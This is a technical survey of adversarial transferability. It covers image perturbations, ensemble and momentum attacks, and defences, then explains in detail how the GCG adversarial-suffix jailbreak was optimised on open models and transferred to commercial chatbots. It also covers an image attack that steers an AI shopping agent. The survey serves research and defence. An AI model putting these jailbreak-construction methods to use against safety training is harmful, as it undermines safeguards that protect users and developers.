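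Different classifiers may be fooled by the same perturbation because of the data they learn from. Tramèr and colleagues gave evidence for this with an attack that uses no model. They averaged all the images of 3s and all the images of 7s separately, then shifted each digit along the difference between the two averages, toward the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The digits remained readable, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

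Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this into a general account. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and consider two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

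$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A fragile feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns fragile features as readily as robust ones. If fragile features are part of the data, separately trained classifiers will tend to learn the same ones, and an attack on those features will work on every classifier that learned them.

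Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations really contain useful features:

1. They took each training image and chose a new label for it, so that a picture of a dog might get the label "cat".
2. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier give the image the new label.
3. They stored the altered image under the new label. To a person, it still looked like a dog, and the label looked like a mistake.
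4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

They did this in two ways. In one version the new labels were random, so the visible content of an image was almost no help in predicting its label. In the other, every class got one fixed wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible content would learn to give wrong answers on the test images. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet.

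| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifiers scored far above the 10% or so expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, and they could have learned the right answers only from the perturbations. The possible exception is the random version, where visible content might still have leaked. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where visible content points to the wrong label.

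Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but this is the pattern one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. Preetum Nakkiran tested the converse by building perturbations that deliberately did not transfer, and a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful.

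Nakkiran's result also limits the account, since it shows that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature of the data, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. Their account also does not specify in advance which fragile features a given network will learn, so it cannot explain why attacks transfer well between one pair of networks and badly between another, or why targeted attacks on ImageNet so often produced an incorrect label other than the one the attacker chose.

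### Crowded features inside the network

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store features. A layer with 500 values can represent thousands of features if each is a direction in the space of those values and only a few are active at a time. This is called superposition. Because there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, and their side effects add up on the feature that decides the label.

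Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small models in which they could calculate the best attack from the angles between feature directions. PGD's perturbations nearly matched it, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features converged. The arrangement depends on correlations in the training data, which may explain why models trained on the same data share weaknesses. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, most of which had an artificially narrow layer. They describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

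Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reinterpret the relabeled images in these terms, arguing that a classifier can learn from the perturbations because they contain combinations of useful features that interfere with each other. In small models, they found that more superposition generally made a model easier to fool, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a full-size ResNet18, they could test only the second effect, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real network, and they could measure superposition only indirectly. They note that there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

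### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

All of these accounts concern changes to the image. Gupta and colleagues instead studied attacks that change the values inside the network, and proved a result about two networks that compute the same function.

The first network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and takes its dot product with a weight vector $w$, so that $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second stores the same information in different coordinates. Its internal vector is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ for some invertible matrix $Q$, and its weights are $Q^\top w$. Its output is

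$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot Q Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

The matrix cancels out for every input, including altered ones. Any input-space attack therefore does exactly the same damage to both networks.

A representation-space attack adds a vector $\delta$ to a network's internal values. The same $\delta$ changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. Here $Q$ does not cancel, so the two changes are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^\top w = w$, meaning that both networks apply the same readout vector to their internal values.

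Gupta and colleagues then calculated how much of the damage survives if $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. The best attack of a given length on the first network points along $w$. Its effect on the second, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is the transfer ratio

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a random direction. Its average is zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For $H = 4{,}096$, the length of the vectors in some of the language models they tested, that is about 0.012. The chance that the ratio exceeds 0.1 in either direction is at most about 3 in a billion.

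This is consistent with the finding that transfer depends on how models arrange their features. A rotation leaves the angles between feature directions unchanged, so two networks can have the same interference, and the same weaknesses to altered images, even if they represent features in completely different coordinates.

The proof has a narrow scope. Separately trained networks do not compute identical functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such networks may differ by more than a random rotation. The proof gives a reason to expect input-space attacks to transfer between similar networks, but it does not predict how often they will.

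In their experiment with ten ResNet18 networks, perturbations of the pixels transferred and perturbations of the internal values mostly did not, which fits the prediction. Larger budgets strengthened the internal attacks on the networks they were computed on but did not help them transfer. The pixel attacks are less informative than they look, because the budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest is about four times 16/255, which leaves room for visible traces of the chosen class.

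Soft prompts did transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same model, though they had failed to transfer between separately developed ones. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Many prompts computed on one of these worked just as well on the others, although success still varied widely between random seeds. The internal vectors of any two of these models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models. The team similarly argues that image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between models that accept both images and text because each model converts images into internal vectors in its own way.

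A second similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, was as high as 0.99 even for some pairs of separately developed models. Representation-space attacks can still fail to transfer between such models, because the measure ignores rotations, and a rotation is enough to stop these attacks from transferring.

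## Optimizing against several surrogates at once

Attacks that take plain repeated steps transfer worse than single-step attacks, as the 2026 review of image attacks found, and adding steps can make the transfer even worse. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) showed this with 1,000 photographs, a budget of 16/255 and Inception v3 as the surrogate. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, the images fooled other networks less and less often. Ten steps fooled Inception v3 every time but fooled a 152-layer ResNet 16.2% of the time, compared with 25.3% for a single step.

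An attack optimized against one surrogate can overfit to it, because some of the changes that raise that network's loss don't raise the loss of others. Liu and colleagues found an example in 2016 when they mapped the labels that five networks gave to images around a photograph of an anemone fish. VGG-16 misclassified images in a small hole inside the region where it otherwise recognized the fish. The other four networks had no such hole, so an image there fools only VGG-16.

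In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the part of a perturbation that is specific to the surrogate. Their surrogate was a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They computed perturbations on inputs with almost no content, either random noise or the average of all the images in a dataset, and then added them to real photographs. These perturbations still worked on the surrogate, but they lost more of their effect than ordinary perturbations did on two models of different design. They kept more of their effect on another version of CLIP. Yu and colleagues therefore compute a gradient on a nearly contentless input at every step and subtract from the main gradient the part that points in the same direction.

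Dong and colleagues compare computing an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogates serve as the training data, and an unseen target serves as the test. An attacker can therefore adapt the usual ways of reducing overfitting, which are to use more data, a steadier optimizer and altered copies of the data.

### The ensemble objective

More data means more surrogates. For a targeted attack on $K$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes a weighted sum of their losses on the chosen label $y^*$:

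$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \, L(f_i(x'), y^*) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are usually equal. The constraint keeps every pixel within the budget. An untargeted attack instead maximizes the same sum, computed with the true label. GCG, a 2023 search method for adversarial suffixes, can sum losses over several language models in the same way. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which introduced GCG, used Vicuna and Guanaco models.

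Linear classifiers show why this helps. In the earlier worked example, two sets of weights had a cosine of 0.2, so a transferred attack kept a fifth of a direct attack's effect. Suppose the attacker has $K$ such classifiers, and each one's weights are the sum of a part common to all and a part of its own. The attacker moves the image along the average of the weights. The common part survives the averaging, while the individual parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. If any two classifiers have a cosine of $c$, the share of a direct attack's effect that reaches a new classifier of the same kind is

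$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/K}}$$

For $c = 0.2$ this gives 0.20 with one surrogate, 0.32 with four and 0.43 with 64, and it never exceeds 0.45. Averaging removes only what differs between the surrogates, so a quirk that all of them share and the target lacks stays in the attack.

An attacker can combine the surrogates' losses, their probabilities, or their logits, which are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Liu and colleagues averaged probabilities in 2016, and noted that this does not directly push any single model to output the chosen label. Suppose one surrogate gives that label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The loss on the averaged probability is only 0.8, and nearly all of its gradient comes from the surrogate that the image already fools. The average of the two losses is 3.5, and almost all of it comes from the second surrogate. Dong and colleagues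 compared the three methods by attacking three networks and testing on a fourth. Combining logits worked best every time, though by modest margins. Against Inception v3, momentum attacks succeeded 87.9% of the time with logits, 83.3% with probabilities and 81.9% with losses.

### The targeted gains of 2016

Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks computed on a single ImageNet classifier almost never transferred. They then held out each of their five networks in turn and computed the attack on the other four together.

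| Target | Best single surrogate | Other four networks together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The ensemble's perturbations were about 30% larger, but size alone does not explain the gain, because larger perturbations had not helped with a single surrogate. Similarity between architectures probably explains part of it. Each ResNet faced an ensemble that included two other ResNets, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had the lowest rates, faced ensembles with no network from their own families. Untargeted attacks also improved, fooling the held-out network at least 94% of the time with smaller perturbations than before. The four-network images that the team submitted to Clarifai came from this experiment.

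The gain appeared only with multi-step attacks, as one-step targeted attacks transferred no better from four networks than from one. Liu and colleagues suspected the reason was that a one-step attack moves an image along a single straight line, which crosses the regions of only a few labels. In the planes of images they mapped, each network assigned at most 21 of its 1,000 labels.

### Averaging over steps and over versions of the image

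Momentum averages over the attacker's own path. At each step the attacker adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total $g$, and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Transfer peaked when $\mu$ was about 1, which makes $g$ the plain sum of all the gradients so far. One odd gradient near a hole like VGG-16's can then no longer reverse the attack's direction. Dong and colleagues found that momentum kept the direction steadier from step to step. They also suggest that it makes fuller use of the same budget, because a pixel that moves the same way every time ends up farther from its original value. The larger change may by itself improve transfer. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive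 Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive step to eight momentum attacks and reports generally higher success.

Random resizing averages over versions of the image. Model builders resize, crop and rotate training images to prevent overfitting, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied a similar method to the image under attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, with probability one half, they enlarged the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels, padded it with zeros to 330, and computed the gradient through the result. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions. They also tried rotation and flipping, but attacks using resizing with padding transferred best.

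The table shows their success rates with a budget of 15/255 and ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The last column is for a network trained to resist transferred attacks.

| Attack on ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | Defended Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated steps | 99.1% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Random resizing | 99.2% | 53.8% | 6.9% |
| Momentum | 99.0% | 50.1% | 9.0% |
| Both | 99.2% | 78.9% | 19.0% |

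Without the two techniques, six surrogates together fooled Inception v3 43.7% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ResNet-152 alone. With both techniques, the six reached 80.7%, hardly more than ResNet-152 alone. The gains from the techniques and the extra surrogates therefore seem to partly overlap. Against the defended network the gains did add up, and using six surrogates raised success from 19.0% to 39.4%.

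*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that adding resizing hurts transfer when the surrogate is a robust model trained on adversarial examples.

### Weighting the surrogates

Equal weights let one surrogate's idiosyncrasies drown out another's more useful gradient. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, set the weights by testing transfer inside the ensemble. At every step they move the image along surrogate $i$'s gradient alone and record the loss $s_{k,i}$ that this causes in each other surrogate $k$. They compare it with $s_{k,k}$, the loss from using $k$'s own gradient:

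$$r_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

The attack gives a large weight to any surrogate with a high $r_i$ and discards the gradient at image positions where the surrogates disagree strongly.

With four small surrogates and a budget of 8/255, this raised average success on eight other classifiers from 26.6% to 45.1% on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, whose images are more realistic, the average rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) still uses the idea, recomputing its weights at each evaluation from how much every surrogate's score has changed since the last one.

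### Number and diversity

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 classifiers as surrogates, where earlier work had used a handful. They altered 100 photographs toward five chosen labels with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on seven other classifiers. Success followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and the chosen label. Each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two. The formula describes the range they measured. It cannot hold forever, because a success rate stops at 100%, and the results for small ensembles varied widely with the choice of models.

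Simple averaging failed at this scale. The gradients of ordinary classifiers point in nearly unrelated directions, so their average shrank toward zero as the ensemble grew, and the optimization stalled. The logarithmic trend appeared only with algorithms that align the surrogates' gradients or reduce their variance. Computation is another limit, because each step needs a gradient from every model, as *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) points out.

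Chuan Liu and colleagues then used 12 CLIP image encoders to attack closed models that accept images and text. An encoder turns an image into a vector, and the attack alters an image so that its vector is close to that of a picture of the target object. At 8/255, the share of GPT-4o's descriptions that mentioned the object ranged from 22% for a car to 58% for a cat. At 16/255 it ranged from 52% to 99%, and it exceeded 90% for three of the five objects. The team cautions that the perturbations looked more like the target object as the ensemble grew, and that at 16/255 the original photograph matters so little that the attack turns into image generation. A model that reports a cat in such a picture may therefore be partly right.

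The variety of surrogates matters as well as their number. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) cites both as established findings, and Chen and colleagues measured them on CIFAR-10. With equal weights, two surrogates fooled convolutional targets 9.5% of the time and transformers 6.6%. Adding two more surrogates raised these rates to 31.6% and 24.4%, but each added model had a larger version among the targets. Three convolutional surrogates fooled convolutional targets 50.9% of the time and transformers only 10.8%. Three transformers fooled transformers 69.8% of the time and convolutional networks 36.7%, so transfer was easier from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. The highest single figure was 99.0%, from an ensemble that contained a smaller version of the target.

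Extra surrogates help most when one of them resembles the target, but someone attacking a closed model cannot check whether any of them does. Even a large ensemble can fail completely. For example, when researchers optimized image jailbreaks against eight vision-language models at once, the jailbreaks did not transfer.

### Surrogates for GPT-4o

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) measured how adding surrogates one at a time affected an attack on a closed model. Their attacker is a merchant who alters an expensive product's picture so that an AI shopping assistant picks it despite an instruction to buy the cheapest item. Each of 200 simulated shop screens showed one expensive and one cheap product, and the attack succeeded if the model clicked on the expensive one. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the attack used momentum and random resizing. On unaltered screens,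 GPT-4o clicked on the expensive product 2% of the time.

| Surrogates | Success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% |
| The same two and MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| The same three and InternVL | 45% |

Attacking two surrogates jointly succeeded more often than the two single-surrogate attacks combined. Even if those two attacks had worked on entirely different screens, using both in turn would have reached only 29%, so the joint optimization must have found perturbations that neither surrogate led to alone. The next two steps are much weaker evidence, since each amounts to about four screens out of 200. Qian and Kang conclude that attacking what CLIP-based models have in common gives most of the transfer, with diminishing returns after two strong surrogates.

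A further test supports the idea that the shared part belongs to a family of models. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the reference CLIP encoder, 52% against EVA-CLIP, a related model, and 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT, which are not CLIP models. The 82% is a white-box result, however, so some of the drop would be expected on any new model, and none of these figures are for GPT-4o.

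Qian and Kang call this test preliminary and describe all their rates as rounded, descriptive summaries. In the GPT-4o test, the model received one screenshot and returned one click, whereas a working shopping agent might notice the price in later steps. The attacker also had to know the page layout in advance, which a real merchant might not. The test used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is better evidence about the value of a second surrogate than about the closed models of late 2026.

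### Training on transferred examples

Defenders can use the same method. Adversarially training a model on one-step examples computed on the model itself can cause gradient masking, which had already made a defense fail in Papernot's experiments. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found gradient masking in large ImageNet classifiers too. A defended Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples computed on itself and up to 40.8% of those transferred from other models.

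Their remedy computes many of the adversarial training examples on other models with fixed weights. For each batch of images, it randomly picks either the model in training or one of the fixed models, and replaces half the images with one-step adversarial examples computed on that model. The model in training cannot weaken an attack computed on a fixed model, so it has to learn to classify the altered images.

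They tested the result with 20 attacks from three models that were not used in training, at a budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates for Inception ResNet v2.

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on the model itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

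The worst transferred attack now raised the model's error rate only about seven points above its rate on unaltered images. The model ranked first among 70 defenses in the opening round of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. It gave little protection against an attacker who had its weights, because repeated-step attacks computed directly on it worked about as well as before. Tramèr and colleagues considered this weakness tolerable when attackers lacked the weights, because repeated-step attacks transferred poorly. Their formal guarantee is similarly limited to future transferred attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

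Within months, Dong and colleagues had made repeated-step attacks transfer. Momentum and six surrogates fooled three models with this defense between 23.3% and 40.3% of the time, against 9.9% to 18.7% for plain repeated steps. Random resizing raised the range to between 39.4% and 44.6% in Xie and colleagues' tests. In both cases, though, the six surrogates included the other two defended models, so the attacker had close relatives of the target trained in the same way. Chen and colleagues removed that advantage by using only ordinary surrogates of different designs. On CIFAR-10, at half the budget, their attacks on models with this defense succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. (Their table labels the figures as accuracy, but their discussion treats them as attack success.)

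Chuan Liu and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained classifiers, one of them with this defense, using only ordinarily trained surrogates. Enlarging the ensemble made up for the lack of surrogates similar to the targets, raising attack success on adversarially trained models by more than 20% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

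## Searching for an adversarial suffix with gradients

Every image attack described so far changes pixel values by small amounts. A language model reads discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change a token slightly and can only replace it with another. The first two generations of Meta's Llama models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives the attacker 31,999 alternatives at each position in a prompt.

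The model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and everything it computes after that is differentiable. An attacker with the weights can therefore adjust the embeddings by following the gradient. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that such attacks are relatively trivial to construct, but they produce soft prompts, which typically don't correspond to any text an attacker could send to a closed model. Trying every possible suffix is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens.

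In June 2023, the best available searches still did badly against chat models. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested two of them, ARCA and GBDA, by having each choose 30 tokens to make a model output a particular toxic word. When the tokens came right after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, an open chat model, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

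Such low rates could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems known to have solutions. They placed up to a million different token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text, ran GPT-2 on each, and picked an output that occurred about once in a million runs. The search then had to find any sequence that produced this output. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5%. Both searches failed on most of the problems even though GPT-2 was the easiest of the three models to attack, so their failures on Vicuna were poor evidence that it was safe.

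The same team also attacked four chat models that accept images, changing the image instead of the text, and every attack succeeded. They conjectured that a better text search would work on text-only models too. A month later, Carlini and Nasr co-wrote the paper that introduced such a search.

### HotFlip, universal triggers and AutoPrompt

That search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), reuses ideas from several earlier methods. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to get useful information about text from a gradient. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, in which the symbol present has a 1 and all the others have a 0. Swapping symbol $a$ for symbol $b$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If the entries are treated as ordinary numbers $e_a$ and $e_b$, the swap changes the loss by about

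$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_a}$$

One run of backpropagation estimates the effect of every possible swap at every position, whereas measuring the effects exactly takes a separate run of the model for each swap. Changing an average of about 4% of the characters was enough to fool a news classifier.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied the same estimate to whole words and averaged the gradient over many inputs to find a short text that works in front of any input. Three words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers also found early cases of transfer. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they averaged the gradients of two models to find single-word triggers, then tested these on a third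 model not used in the search. On pairs where one sentence did follow from the other, each of the five best words cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to about 1% or less. A trigger computed on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter version.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) was designed to find prompts that elicit knowledge from a model rather than attack it, but its method is the closest predecessor of GCG. It uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for one position, then runs the model on each to find the best. This check matters because the gradient approximates the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), improved the shortlist by estimating gradients at several possible swaps instead of only at the current token.

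### The loss on an affirmative opening

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer the request "Explain how to do X", where X is something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends a 20-token suffix. Searching for the suffix requires a loss that falls as the model comes closer to complying.

Zou and colleagues used a loss that measures how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing and repeating the request, as in "Sure, here is how to do X". They expected a model that began this way to continue with the answer, and Carlini and colleagues had already found that a reply that begins with harmful text usually continues with it. Zou and colleagues decided against measuring the likelihood of one complete answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and a suffix fitted to one answer would suit only one request.

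If $x$ is everything the model reads, including the suffix, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the tokens of the desired opening, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the opening has eight tokens. If the model gives the first a probability of 0.0001, because it is about to refuse, and each of the others 0.9, the loss is about 9.9, most of it from the first token. If a better suffix raises the first token's probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.8, and the model writes the whole opening 43% of the time when it samples its output.

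Targeting only the first word, "Sure", would be a mistake. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix asking the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make it begin that way. Repeating the request in the target keeps the reply on topic.

The loss is only a proxy for compliance, since a model can agree in its first sentence and then refuse or say nothing useful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judging success by the opening alone gives much higher attack success rates than having GPT-4o judge the reply's meaning.

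### One step of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and repeats these steps, here with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

1. Run the surrogate on the request and the current suffix, and use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are the ones that should lower the loss most. This gives 5,120 possible single-token changes.
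3. Draw 512 of these changes at random.
4. Run the surrogate on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and return to step 1.

Evaluating the exact loss corrects errors in the gradient estimates. Suppose the current loss is 9.0 and the gradient entry of the current token is 0.2. Token $b$ has an entry of −1.1 and token $c$ has one of −0.5, so the estimated losses after a swap are 7.7 and 8.3. If the exact losses are 9.4 for $b$ and 8.1 for $c$, the search chooses $c$ over $b$. The search moves to the best of the 512 candidates even when that suffix is worse than the current one, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

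Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which takes 256,000 exact evaluations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every possible single-token change without a shortlist would take about 640,000 evaluations for one step, more than twice as many as the entire search.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in where it tries replacement tokens. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix and uses all 512 evaluations there, while GCG spreads them over the whole suffix. This probably helps because some positions have no good replacement at a given step, and AutoPrompt wastes the step whenever it picks one of them.

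The researchers compared the two searches, along with GBDA and PEZ, on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. GBDA and PEZ adjust continuous stand-ins for tokens and convert them to real tokens. The first test had 100 harmful strings, and the search had to make the model output each one exactly. In the second, the search used 25 requests to find a single suffix, which the researchers then tried on 100 other requests.

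| Search | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama 2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

GCG and AutoPrompt score almost the same in the third column because Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak. They differ more in the exact-string results and on Llama 2, which was harder to jailbreak. All of these results are white-box.

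### One suffix for 25 requests and several models

The second test required a universal attack, which takes two changes to the basic search. First, the search adds up the losses of several requests, each with its own target opening, and chooses the token swap that lowers the total. It also adds up the gradients to make the shortlist, after limiting each gradient's length to 1 so that no single request dominates. Second, the search begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with all 25.

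On Llama 2, the suffix found this way worked on 88% of the 25 requests used in the search and on 84% of new ones, while suffixes each optimized for a single request worked 56% of the time. The two tests used different sets of requests, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the gains from averaging in image attacks.

To make suffixes transfer, the researchers also added up the losses of several models. A gradient over one-hot vectors has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so adding gradients from different models is simple only if the models share a vocabulary, as Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B do. The finished suffix is ordinary text, so the attacker can send it to any model, including one that tokenizes it differently. With 25 requests and four models, testing each candidate suffix takes 100 runs instead of one, so a late step of the search, which tests 512 candidates,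 takes 51,200 runs.

### The test on commercial chatbots

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had succeeded against Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang, one of the researchers, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. The team had not planned to attack commercial products and was surprised when the attack worked.

For the systematic test, the researchers optimized two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, with different random seeds. They optimized a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They joined the three to make a fourth, longer suffix. Each search used 25 requests and ran for 500 steps, and they kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the surrogates.

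They sent 388 other requests from AdvBench to five closed models, in the versions available in 2023. AdvBench is their benchmark of harmful instructions, which an uncensored version of Vicuna wrote based on their examples. A reply counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, and sometimes a person had to judge this. The last row of the table counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked on it.

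| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
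| The three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The first two rows are the baseline. GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the requests with no attack, so the suffixes did not cause every success in its column. The other models answered almost none. Claude 2's baseline was zero, so even its 2.1% (eight of 388 requests) is an increase.

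Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the attack success rate against Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but did not raise it against GPT-4. Joining the suffixes made GPT-3.5 much easier to jailbreak, but GPT-4 more often failed to understand the long, garbled input and asked the user to clarify it.

The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, are not comparable with the others because they come from a more lenient test. The researchers ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at settings that always give the same reply to a prompt. They let PaLM 2 choose its words partly at random, collected eight replies to each prompt, and counted a success if the model complied in any of them. If the replies were independent and every request equally hard, a suffix that worked on only 4.7% of single replies would reach 31.7% under this rule. The true rate for a single reply may be higher, because some requests are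 easier than others and several successful replies to the same request count only once.

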